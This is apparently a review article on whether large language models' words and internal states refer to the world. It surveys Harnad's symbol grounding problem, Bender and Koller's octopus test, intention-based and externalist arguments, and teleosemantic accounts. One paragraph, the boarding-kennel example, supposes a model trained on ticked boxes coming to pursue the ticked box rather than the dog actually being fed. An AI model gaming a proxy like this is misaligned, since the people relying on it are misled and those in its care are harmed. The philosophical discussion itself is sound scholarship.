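# Symbol grounding for large language models: whether their representations connect to the world

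## The symbol grounding problem and how it applies to language models

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols can have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who interpret them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) as a challenge to a theory then prominent in artificial intelligence, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the question because they learn mostly from text yet produce sensible sentences about dogs, cities and wars. Researchers disagree on whether anything inside such a model is about dogs, or whether its output is about dogs only because a person reads it that way.

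### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of tokens (scratches on paper, holes in a tape, events in a computer) combined and recombined by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. An observer can still give the whole system a consistent meaning, as an accountant does when taking the symbols in a payroll program to stand for employees and wages. Harnad worried that this meaning comes from the accountant rather than the program. To him, a computer that only shuffles symbols seemed to be like a book, whose words mean something because readers know the language. The philosopher John Searle had made a related point in 1980 with the "Chinese room", arguing that he could follow by hand a program that answers Chinese questions in perfect Chinese and still understand no Chinese.

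Harnad's own example is a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains Chinese characters using only more Chinese characters. Learning Chinese as a second language from this book alone would be very hard but perhaps not impossible. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, and Harnad attributes their success to their first language and their knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to another. Harnad thought this second task was impossible, and that it more closely matched the position of a purely symbolic mind.

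In a footnote to his 1990 paper, Harnad claims that the entire body of Chinese literature, computer programs included, would help the second learner no more than the dictionary does, since all of it consists of symbols too. The footnote matters more now because that body of text resembles a language model's training data. Harnad gives no separate argument for the claim, and much of the current dispute is about whether a large enough body of text carries something that a dictionary lacks.

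Harnad's solution starts from the senses. When a creature sees a horse, its brain forms analog copies of the shapes projected on the retina, which Harnad calls iconic representations. Comparing these icons lets the creature tell two horses apart and judge how similar they are. Icons are not enough to identify which things are horses, because those of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. Identifying horses requires a categorical representation, which is a detector, usually learned, for the features that distinguish horses from animals or objects the creature might confuse with them. The word "horse" names what this detector picks out. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn such detectors from icons paired with feedback about names.

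Grounded words can then be combined to define new ones. Someone who knows what "horse" and "stripes" refer to, but has never seen a zebra, can recognise one from the definition "a striped horse". Harnad's proposed behavioural test of grounding is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

### Harnad on language models

Applying the 1990 paper to language models takes some care because they are neural networks, which Harnad then held are not symbol systems and so escape the problem. But the networks in his proposal received sensory input, while a language model receives words. In 2023 the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière circulated a draft of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which applies Harnad's question to networks that compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. Harnad replied in *Vector Grounding?*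 (2023) that using vectors makes no difference, because vector algebra is mathematics and mathematical symbols have arbitrary shapes like any others.

Harnad's present view rests on a distinction between direct and indirect grounding. In *Language writ large* (2025), he imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. Alone, the castaway can learn which are edible only through trial and error and its consequences, which is direct grounding. A companion who already knew could instead describe the edible ones. This would be indirect grounding, and it would work as long as the castaway already understood the words in the description.

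To estimate how many words a person must learn directly, Harnad and colleagues treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps define. They then looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be learned through definitions. That set had about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, and Harnad does not claim that children learn exactly such a set and then stop. The argument requires only that some words are connected to things by some means other than words.

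A text-only model has no such starting set, so on this view it lacks both direct and indirect grounding. It can still give a human reader indirect grounding, as a dictionary can, because only the reader's words need to be grounded. Harnad says he was surprised by how well the models perform, and guesses that so much text contains regularities that partly make up for the missing grounding. His *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, from December 2025, is the latest statement of the position and calls their success "cheating" with a superhuman store of other people's sentences. It holds that grounding requires the ability to act on the things that words name, not just to receive input from them. A robot with human-scale abilities might qualify. By this criterion, a text-only model is ungrounded regardless of what is inside it or how good its written answers are.

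### What a language model computes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table assigns each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the vector at every position using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Attention lets a layer use information from earlier positions when it adjusts the vector at the current one. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and position. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed as the model runs. A pattern of activations counts as a representation only if it stands for something and can therefore be wrong about it.

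From the last vector the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The dog chased the", the token "cat" might receive 0.25 and "parliament" one in a million. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, consists of next-token prediction: a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in some human text and shifts the weights slightly so as to make that token more likely. The measure of error is surprisal,

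surprisal = −log₂ p(next token | preceding tokens),

so that "cat" would cost 2 bits and "parliament" about 20. Dogs appear nowhere in this formula. It scores a widespread falsehood and a widespread truth in the same way, by whether people wrote them.

Post-training changes how the model is scored. Developers train it further on human feedback, or on success at tasks such as writing a program that runs. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière base their most straightforward argument on this stage, because the accuracy of an answer depends on how the world is.

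Many language models now also take images as input. In a common design, a second network turns patches of the image into vectors of the same length as the token vectors, and the model's layers process both together. Some robotics models use more kinds of data. Google's Gemini Robotics, which Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, learns from images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of its movements. The 2025 perspective article *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* presents such additions as attempts to avoid the grounding problem. Image input alone would satisfy neither side of the argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model with image input might still represent only patterns among pixels, and Harnad also requires action.

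### Probes and causal interventions

Nobody can read a vector of thousands of numbers by eye, so researchers use a probe, a small model trained to read some fact from another model's activations. To look for latitude, for example, they run a few thousand city names through the language model, record the activations **h** at the last token of each name, and fit a formula such as

estimated latitude = **w** · **h** + b

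on some of the cities. They then test it on the others. If the estimates for the unseen cities are good, the activations contain information about latitude in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

A probe can mislead in two ways. It is trained on correct answers that the researcher supplies, so a powerful probe may learn to compute something the language model never computed. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on shuffled answers or on the representations of an untrained network. A probe may also detect information that the model contains but does not use.

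A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information it encodes. The researcher changes or removes part of the computation and looks for a change in the output. For example, a researcher might replace the activations for "Paris" at some layer with those for "Rome" and see whether a sentence about the city's country now ends in "Italy". Making a random change of the same size helps check that the effect isn't merely due to disrupting the activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière report evidence from such experiments that models trained on board games can encode the position on the board in a way that causally affects the moves they output.

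A clean intervention shows that a state helps produce the model's text, but it doesn't fully answer Harnad's question. The researcher chose the label "Paris", and whether the state means Paris for the model itself depends on what it takes for a state to be about a city.

### Five senses of grounding

Critics who call language models ungrounded often mean several things at once. The common complaint, as Pavlick (2023) describes it in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, is that models trained only on text have no access to the physical, perceptual, goal-oriented or social settings in which people use language. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding", and the word "dog" can illustrate each.

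- Referential grounding connects a representation to its referent, the thing in the world that it is about. Here that means dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects the representation of "dog" to representations from perception and movement, such as a visual image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to the representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure that they use "dog" for the same concept, for instance when it turns out that one of them includes wolves.
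- Epistemic grounding connects "dog" to a store of information, such as a database entry on what dogs eat. Engineers who call a chatbot's answer "grounded" because it rests on retrieved documents have this sense in mind.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that the referential sense is basic. Linking the word "dog" to "pet" and "furry" leaves open what connects any of these words to the world, as a dictionary does. Linking it to a database entry leaves the same problem, because the entry's contents also need a source of meaning. Two speakers can align their uses of "dog" only if their thoughts already have content. Linking the word to an inner image connects one representation to another, but something must still make the image represent dogs. They allow one small exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

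The elimination is convincing for three of the four rivals. It also works against sensorimotor grounding as the list defines it, but Harnad means something stronger by the term. In the 1990 paper, the link from a horse to its icon is already a causal link to something outside the head. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad agrees that the problem concerns referents and identifies grounding with the capacity to recognise and manipulate them. Both sides therefore accept that a representation has to connect to the world. They disagree about whether it must do so through a body, or whether a long chain through other people's writing can be enough, provided that training selected the model's states for the information they carry. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, also accepts that the referential sense is the one that matters for language models, but holds that the problem remains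 unsolved.

### Reference, understanding and truth

Reference implies less than people often assume. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in a scene, and many philosophers accept that their activity represents edges, but nobody supposes that the cells understand edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly caution that having internal states with content does not imply that a language model has a mind, understands language or is conscious.

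Harnad also distinguishes grounding from understanding. He holds that understanding a sentence includes what it feels like to understand it, and that a robot that passed every test of grounding would leave the existence of such feelings unexplained. Someone could therefore deny that a chatbot understands anything and still hold that its states refer to dogs.

Factual accuracy is also separate from grounding. "Canberra is the largest city in Australia" is a false statement about Canberra, and it can only be about Canberra if the name refers to that city. A model's mistakes therefore don't prove that its words fail to refer. Accuracy does little to prove that they do refer, since a printed almanac can be entirely accurate even though it gets all its meaning from its readers.

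### Referents, relevance and goals

Suppose a language model keeps the records of a boarding kennel, and one of the dogs is called Rex. The first question is whether the model's internal state for "Rex" refers to that dog or only to a name that recurs in the files. This is the question of referents, the one Harnad's dictionary example raises.

A second question is whether the model selects what is relevant. Rex's file may run to two hundred pages, with a single line about a kidney disease that rules out the usual food. A system could refer to Rex correctly and still miss that line. Harnad suspected in 1990 that failures of reference and relevance go together, and he attributed the absurd mistakes of the programs of the day to their lack of grounding. For example, a program might not "know" that a telephone stays where it is when the caller leaves the room. Because this explanation is a hypothesis,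 evidence that a model can refer to things doesn't establish that it can select what is relevant.

The third question concerns goals. The kennel's owner wants Rex fed, and the software records a meal when someone ticks a box. If the developers trained the model on ticked boxes, its goal may have become getting the box ticked rather than getting Rex fed. It could have this goal and still refer correctly to Rex, the food and the box.

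## Whether a model's words refer: thought experiments and chains of use

Suppose a chatbot writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But it can only be false about Peano if the name refers to him, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. The question concerns the model's output, so someone could answer it without knowing anything about the model's internal states. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recommends starting from the output and using theories of what makes the words of a language meaningful instead of theories of what gives mental states their content.

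### The octopus test

The best-known thought experiment in this debate comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to A. It then cuts B off and answers A in B's place.

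Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts their two harder cases. In one, A builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks for B's thoughts. In the other, A is being chased by an angry bear, has grabbed a couple of sticks and asks for advice. Vague praise might be an adequate reply about the catapult, but advice about the bear requires knowing what bears and sticks are, and the octopus has never encountered either. Bender and Koller expect A to discover that the octopus is not B.

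The argument has six steps:

1. The octopus receives only form, meaning the signals themselves without the situations they describe.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language. Bender and Koller treat it as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns the world.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal that connection. The octopus may notice that "coconut" and "rope" occur in similar messages, but this doesn't tell it which objects they name.
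4. So the octopus cannot learn meaning.
5. Because it hasn't learned meaning, it will fail when A needs help with something new.
6. A language model that learns only from text is in the same position as the octopus.

Step 5 is a prediction about behaviour that language models have proved wrong. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears (back away slowly, don't run, hold the sticks up to look bigger) and can find faults in a catapult that nobody has built before. Part of the explanation is that a model has read far more than the octopus overheard. Two castaways might never mention bears, while the internet is full of survival guides. The octopus therefore lacks both contact with the world and enough text, and the story makes it hard to tell which lack would expose it. Step 6 is also less secure than it was in 2020, since many models now learn from images and human feedback as well.

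The failed prediction leaves open whether the models have learned meaning. Anyone who still accepts step 5 should conclude that they have, and that one of the earlier steps is mistaken. But someone could instead give up step 5 and hold that a system can offer excellent advice about bears without meaning anything by it. Better performance can't show which response is right, because both are consistent with it.

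Learning what a word means is different from producing a word that has a meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller argue about the first and do not directly consider the second. Even if the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, the word "coconut" in its messages might refer to coconuts.

### The argument from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If they are right, the chatbot's sentence about Peano is neither true nor false, and nothing in it refers to Peano.

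Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two unrelated words with this spelling, one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Sita believes the animal is in the window, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will take her to be talking about the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said was false. If they're right, her intention settles what "bat" meant, even when her audience has a more sensible interpretation.

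Many other expressions depend on the speaker in a similar way. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model produces such a sentence without intending one of the readings, there is no fact about which reading is correct.

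Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, including the many it might seem to leave unaffected. A string of letters means nothing in itself, and a community could adopt any of countless conventions for using it, so a speaker has to follow a particular one. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which she is speaking. Similarly, "Peano" refers to the mathematician only if the speaker is following the convention that ties the name to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, since small children use words meaningfully without thinking about conventions. For Sita to mean the flying mammal by "bat", it is enough that she has a concept of it, that the concept corresponds to the word, and that a thought containing the concept explains why she spoke.

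They give several reasons for denying that models have even implicit attitudes. A model's tokens often don't match the meaningful units of a language. The model is trained to predict tokens, so any beliefs or intentions it had would be about tokens. The same architecture can process proteins or brain scans, and they see nothing in the vectors that marks them as language. They also say that "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.

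The last reason is the weakest, because it is true only of a token's initial vector, before attention has adjusted it to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early Google language model, in which Coenen and colleagues found that the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that two clusters still don't refer to two kinds of thing unless something connects them to those things. That may be correct, but it restates the general grounding problem, and the ambiguity of "bat" adds nothing to it.

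They also need to explain why meaningless text seems meaningful. Suppose an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Sita's sentence about the bat. A passer-by will probably read it as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she reads into the trail "ersatz meaning", and they think people treat chatbots the same way. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the other reading would be irrelevant and obviously false. The pretence is useful because it often gives the reader a true belief.

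This explains the impression of meaning better than it explains the true beliefs. An ant's trail would spell out a correct fact about mammals only by an extraordinary coincidence, but a chatbot does so thousands of times a day. The obvious candidate for explaining why its strings are so often true, when read as ordinary English, is that they derive from sentences people wrote about mammals.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider one proposal of this kind, from Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy keeps Carson's meaning because the machine leaves her text more or less unaltered. They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistical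 properties as ours, a model would learn the same weights from them and produce the same output, so they infer that the words' meanings make no difference to the model. Identical statistics are a strong assumption, though, because people mostly write "it is raining" because of rain. If the words meant something else, they would turn up in different places, unless the world also differed in just the way needed to compensate.

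### Names with histories

The main reply to the argument from intentions comes from externalism, the view that a word's reference depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke rejected an older theory that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. He argued that people can refer to something even when their description of it is wrong or fits other things too. Someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can still talk about him, even if they can't tell him apart from other famous physicists. A chain of speakers, starting with the parents who named him, connects their use of the name to Feynman.

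Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models using two thought experiments. In the first, Luke, a logic student, knows of Peano only from a one-sentence article that falsely credits Peano with the incompleteness proof. Luke texts the claim to a friend. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fits his description, it would refer to Gödel, who actually produced the proof, and the message would be true. Since the message is false, the name must refer to Peano, even though Luke knows almost nothing correct about him. In the second, ants at a picnic form the same sentence in the sand by chance, and they have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to a chain of other people's uses that connects Luke's word, but not the ants' pattern, to Peano.

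The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both would have had matching beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Externalists can use the same reasoning against the example of the community with different meanings. If two models had identical weights but had learned from different communities, an externalist would expect their words to refer to different things, just as the words of two people with matching beliefs can.

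A model's training text has a history of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with Bender and Koller that form alone doesn't determine reference. But people wrote "Peano" in the training text to talk about Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, without claiming to prove it, that this may be enough to fix what the model's "Peano" refers to, even if the model has no access to that history. For them, the question is whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way that reference requires. They note that chatbots converse in a fairly ordinary way, and treat this as preliminary evidence that chatbots are closer to Luke than to the ants.

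Mandelkern and Linzen also ask whether belonging to a linguistic community requires an intention. Luke intends, in a sense, to talk about whoever proved incompleteness but still refers to Peano, so an intention that specific cannot determine what he refers to. More plausibly, a speaker must intend to use the name as the community does, perhaps without being able to say so. Children meet this condition, but ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet it, but they warn against holding models to a stricter standard than children.

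Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves. Through it he gradually learns to send sensible messages, including one about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that Izzy refers to Peano. If he does, there is reason to doubt Harnad's claim that grounding requires the ability to act on the things that words name. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably human intentions, so his case is weak evidence about language models, which may lack such intentions.

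### Design in place of intention

Kripke wrote that people who receive a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, their later uses of it for the pet don't refer to the emperor. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to meet this requirement while assuming that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions.

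Koch requires a human speaker to intend to follow earlier speakers only when first learning a name. People use familiar names more or less automatically, so it would be too strict to demand this intention every time someone mentions Obama. Once learned, the name keeps its reference as long as the speaker doesn't decide to use it differently. The original intention ensures continuity between other people's use of the name and the learner's own, and Koch argues that in a language model training does this instead. Developers build the model to go on using words as its training texts use them. The chatbot's "Peano" therefore inherits its referent from the people who wrote about Peano. Koch extends the argument to terms for kinds of things, such as "water", "tiger" and "money", because speakers pass these on in much the same way as names.

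The argument assumes that the model has a single use of a name to continue, but many names have more than one bearer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem for Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that an AI system's name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but the dominant source of what a model has read under that name might be a famous boxer. A chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer. Koch has a natural reply, which is that a chatbot can also pick up a name from a user's message and use it with the user's reference. In the credit score case, the name comes from the customer. The same reply covers a user who announces that Peano is an aardvark and asks for a story about him. But if Koch is right, training alone does not determine what a name in a given response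 refers to.

### Objections to the chain

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, accepts much of Kripke's picture but denies that a word's history is enough to determine what it refers to. His objection uses a theory of explanation on which to ask why something happened is to ask why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. If someone asks why John has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, when two of his friends do not, it helps to say that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, if someone asks why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, it helps to say that only H₂O has figured in the word's history. But by the same standard, that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, because every sample of water contains oxygen, so oxygen has figured in the word's history too.

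Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists. This doesn't help by itself, since chemists are also around oxygen whenever they are around water. One could count only the times when chemists discuss pure samples in a scientific setting, but then one has to explain how ordinary speakers defer to exactly those uses. That is hard to do without appealing to the beliefs and abilities that history was supposed to replace.

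Names face a similar difficulty. The chain for "Peano" leads back to a baby, but it leads back equally well to the baby's left foot, which was present whenever his parents used the name. Something about the people involved must have made it a name for the whole child. This seems a serious problem for the claim that history alone creates reference. It matters less to Koch, who needs only the claim that a model can borrow reference that human speakers have already established, however they did so. But borrowing requires more than being affected by someone else's words. For Kripke, it also required the intention to use the name for the same thing as the speaker it came from. Ostertag concludes that if models can have the relevant intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, then no objection of principle prevents their words from referring. Most parties could accept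 that conditional, though Ostertag doubts that either condition holds.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object as internalists, who locate meaning in the minds of speakers and hearers. They argue that externalism best suits names and words like "water", and that it's much less clear what a chain of uses for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and a language model has no obvious location for "here" to pick out. They also argue that tokens lack the right sort of history. One of OpenAI's tokenisers splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", but English speakers haven't handed down "lessness" as a unit.

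The objection about scope seems right, and it limits what Koch can claim about a model's whole vocabulary. The objection about tokens is weaker, because the reader sees the complete word, and printers also assembled "Peano" from separate pieces of type.

Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection applies to human beings too. They hold that words never refer and that only people do, by using words with certain intentions. On their account, Luke's text message and the ants' trail give the reader the same kind of data, and she treats them differently because she suspects that Luke meant something. "Peano" in the chatbot's sentence, they say, refers to nobody, and the sentence is false only relative to how the reader's own capacity for language interprets it. They support this by imagining a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They say such a model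 would have no implications for reference, however fluent it was. An externalist can agree, because trails that ants leave by accident have no history of anyone using them to refer, so the example gives no reason to prefer internalism.

Baggio and Murphy acknowledge that their position also has a drawback. If a chatbot writes a biography of Peano, people need to be able to say that parts of it are false, and not merely false on one reader's interpretation. They suggest that the characters a model plays in conversation, rather than the model itself, might be the members of our linguistic community. Readers could then treat "electron" in an AI-written summary of physics papers as referring to electrons. This is a practical suggestion for assessing output, but it fits poorly with the claim that words never refer.

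### Grammar and designers

Two other philosophers agree with Koch that a chatbot's names refer but think he has given the wrong reason. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is the act of producing words as parts of a language with a certain grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun followed by a verb. The words would still mean that the dog barks, and a listener could still judge them true or false. Dust that settled into the same letters would contain no words. Language models have been shown to be sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning. This argument covers "and" and "perhaps" as well as "Peano", so it is broader than Koch's.

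Green also disputes Koch's claim that models use words in "just the same way" as their training texts. Models process vectors, and as far as anyone knows people don't learn words that way. A text-only model also can't look at a beach ball and call it red, as a person can. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that these differences don't matter, because developers design models to continue existing practices with names, by whatever mechanism, and externalists have never required speakers to recognise the things they name. This seems a fair answer, since Luke couldn't have recognised Peano either.

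Koch then argues that phatic acts do require intentions. Austin described the speaker as uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary. If someone coughs and the noise happens to sound like "go", they haven't said the word "go". Koch also imagines uttering "Buguhajorishka" at random when, unknown to him, somebody has that name. He clearly wouldn't have referred to that person, yet he is a competent speaker of English grammar, which seems to be all that Green requires.

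The cough is a weaker example than it first appears. Koch let a model's design replace the intention Kripke requires, and it's unclear why Green shouldn't let it replace the intention Austin requires. Developers build chatbots to produce English, so a chatbot's English isn't like a person's cough. "Buguhajorishka" is a harder case for Green. He could reply that the name isn't part of the speaker's vocabulary. But to explain why "Peano" is part of the chatbot's vocabulary, he would presumably have to mention that the model got the word from people who used it for Peano. That explanation relies on a chain of uses, which Green had hoped to avoid.

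Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a chain of use connects a model's words to what they name. He thinks that developers use internet posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without regard to what Kant meant. In his view, a chatbot's output gets its meaning from the intentions of its designers, who built it to give true and relevant answers. He compares it to a thermostat, which intends nothing but states a truth when it displays the temperature, because its designers made it to do that. He also describes the automated messages that his bank sends to an email account he shares with his son, who is also named Samuel. Each "Samuel" in the messages refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind.

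The comparison with counting is misleading. The number of times "and" occurs in a book has little to do with what the author believed, but predicting the word after "Peano was born in" depends heavily on where people have said he was born. Wheeler concedes that training gives the model something like an implicit theory of meaning and a conception of the world. He also cites ChatGPT's account of how it works, but this is weak evidence because it repeats published descriptions and can't settle a dispute about what they imply for reference. The appeal to designers is more promising, at least for whole sentences. It is less clear how it could connect "Peano" to Peano, because the designers intended the system to be accurate about millions of subjects and may never have heard of him. In the bank's case, the form each Samuel had filled in supplied the connection.

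### A problem that does not arise

*Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) argues that people should reject the grounding problem for language models rather than try to solve it. Gubelmann traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols in an inner language. Those symbols need to get their meaning from somewhere. He argues that words in a public language face a grounding problem only on theories of meaning that he finds questionable. The problem would apply to language models only if they ran on such an inner language or if one of those theories were correct, and he rejects both. His alternative, as his title suggests, is that the norms governing how people use words are all that meaning requires.

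On this approach, nothing beyond the norms for using "Peano" in English is needed for the chatbot's "Peano" to refer to the man. This position is consistent, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the problem assumes no inner language, so that version doesn't depend on the theory that Gubelmann blames. Also, norms apply to those who take part in a practice, and it is debatable whether a model takes part or only produces text that participants can assess. As Koch notes, Gubelmann has argued elsewhere that language models cannot yet perform speech acts such as asserting or promising.

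### Where the verdicts on "Peano" part

For an ordinary chatbot, Koch, Green and Wheeler all count the Peano sentence as a false statement about Peano. Their disagreements show up with a model that has read a great deal but has come across Peano only once, in Luke's false article. According to Koch, its "Peano" refers to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen would agree if the model belongs to a speech community. But Wheeler says that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions. The only description this model has fits Gödel, so on Wheeler's account the model would seem to be talking about Gödel, and its sentence would be true.

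Wheeler offers a second variation, in which an exact duplicate of a language model comes into existence by accident, without designers or training on human writing. The duplicate would produce the same sentence about Peano, but Wheeler holds that the sentence wouldn't be true or false. Koch's chain wouldn't extend to the duplicate either. Green requires sensitivity to grammar, which the duplicate would share with the original. Unless he adds a requirement about where the words came from, he seems committed to saying that the duplicate also refers to Peano.

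Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach the same verdict in all these cases, because nothing in them gives the model an intention. They and Koch could agree on every detail of how a chatbot works and still disagree about "Peano", because they disagree about whether the intention Kripke describes is essential to reference or is only how people keep their use of a name continuous.

### The limits of arguments from cases

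Few philosophers would deny that Luke can refer to Peano on the basis of one false sentence. If he can, the fact that a model has learned only from text does not show that its words cannot refer. Arguments of this kind can also show that verdicts about reference depend on intention far more often than on sensory contact with the world.

Thought experiments are much less able to show that a model's words do refer. Kripke and Putnam built their theories on judgements about human speakers, who always have both a history with the word and intentions. Those judgements offer little guidance about whether a word refers when a speaker has only one of the two. People's reactions to such cases don't settle the matter, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye would attribute them to pretence. A better chatbot wouldn't settle it either, because the parties already agree about how well chatbots write.

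Even if Koch is entirely right, Harnad's question of whether "Peano" means anything to the chatbot itself remains open. If the name refers only because of the people who wrote and read it, the chatbot so far has no better claim to understanding it than the book to which Harnad compared a computer.

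## Whether a model's internal states refer: information and selection

A chatbot's "Peano" might refer to Peano because of the people who wrote its training text, even if nothing inside the model represents him. Coelho Mollo and Millière start with the model's internal states, arguing that some of them are about things in the world whether or not anyone interprets them, and that these states give meaning to the sentences they help produce. Their argument relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea developed mainly with animals in mind. According to these theories, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about.

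The version of the paper that Coelho Mollo and Millière published in February 2026 sets two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state stands in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

Neither condition mentions meaning or interpretation, so the account doesn't explain one meaningful state by pointing to another.

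### Why information is not enough

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. More generally, a state *s* carries information about a condition *F* if

P(*F* | *s*) > P(*F*)

and some causal connection explains the difference. Relations like this are everywhere, since every effect carries information about its causes. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but as Cojocariu notes, nobody thinks that they have content.

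One possible fix is to require that a system use the information, as a deer does when it runs from smoke. This rules out tree rings but doesn't explain error. Suppose smoke comes from a fire nine times out of ten and from a smoke machine the tenth time. The probability of fire given smoke is then 0.9 instead of 1, but that doesn't make the tenth case an error. A representation has to be capable of being wrong, and probabilities alone don't determine which cases count as errors.

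Selection provides a standard of correctness. Evolution preserved the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex because information about edges helps animals find food and avoid obstacles. Detecting edges is therefore the cells' function, just as pumping blood is the heart's. The same cells can fire when someone looks at a Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which three notched discs make people see the sides of a triangle that isn't there. Since the cells' function is to detect edges and there is no edge where those sides appear, they misrepresent the scene.

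### From text to internal states

Text provides the causal link that the first condition requires. Dogs affect people, people write about dogs, and training on what they write changes a model's weights. This process preserves some of the world's structure. For example, people usually narrate events in the order they happened, so the order of sentences carries information about the order of events.

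This link is long and consists entirely of human beings. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people depend on such links too. Most people who can think about enriched uranium have never been near any, and they learned about it from others who mostly hadn't either. This dependence explains how their thoughts came to be about uranium, but the thoughts don't need someone else's interpretation to be about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière do see a substantial difference between a person, who learns some things from others, and a text-only model, which learns everything that way.

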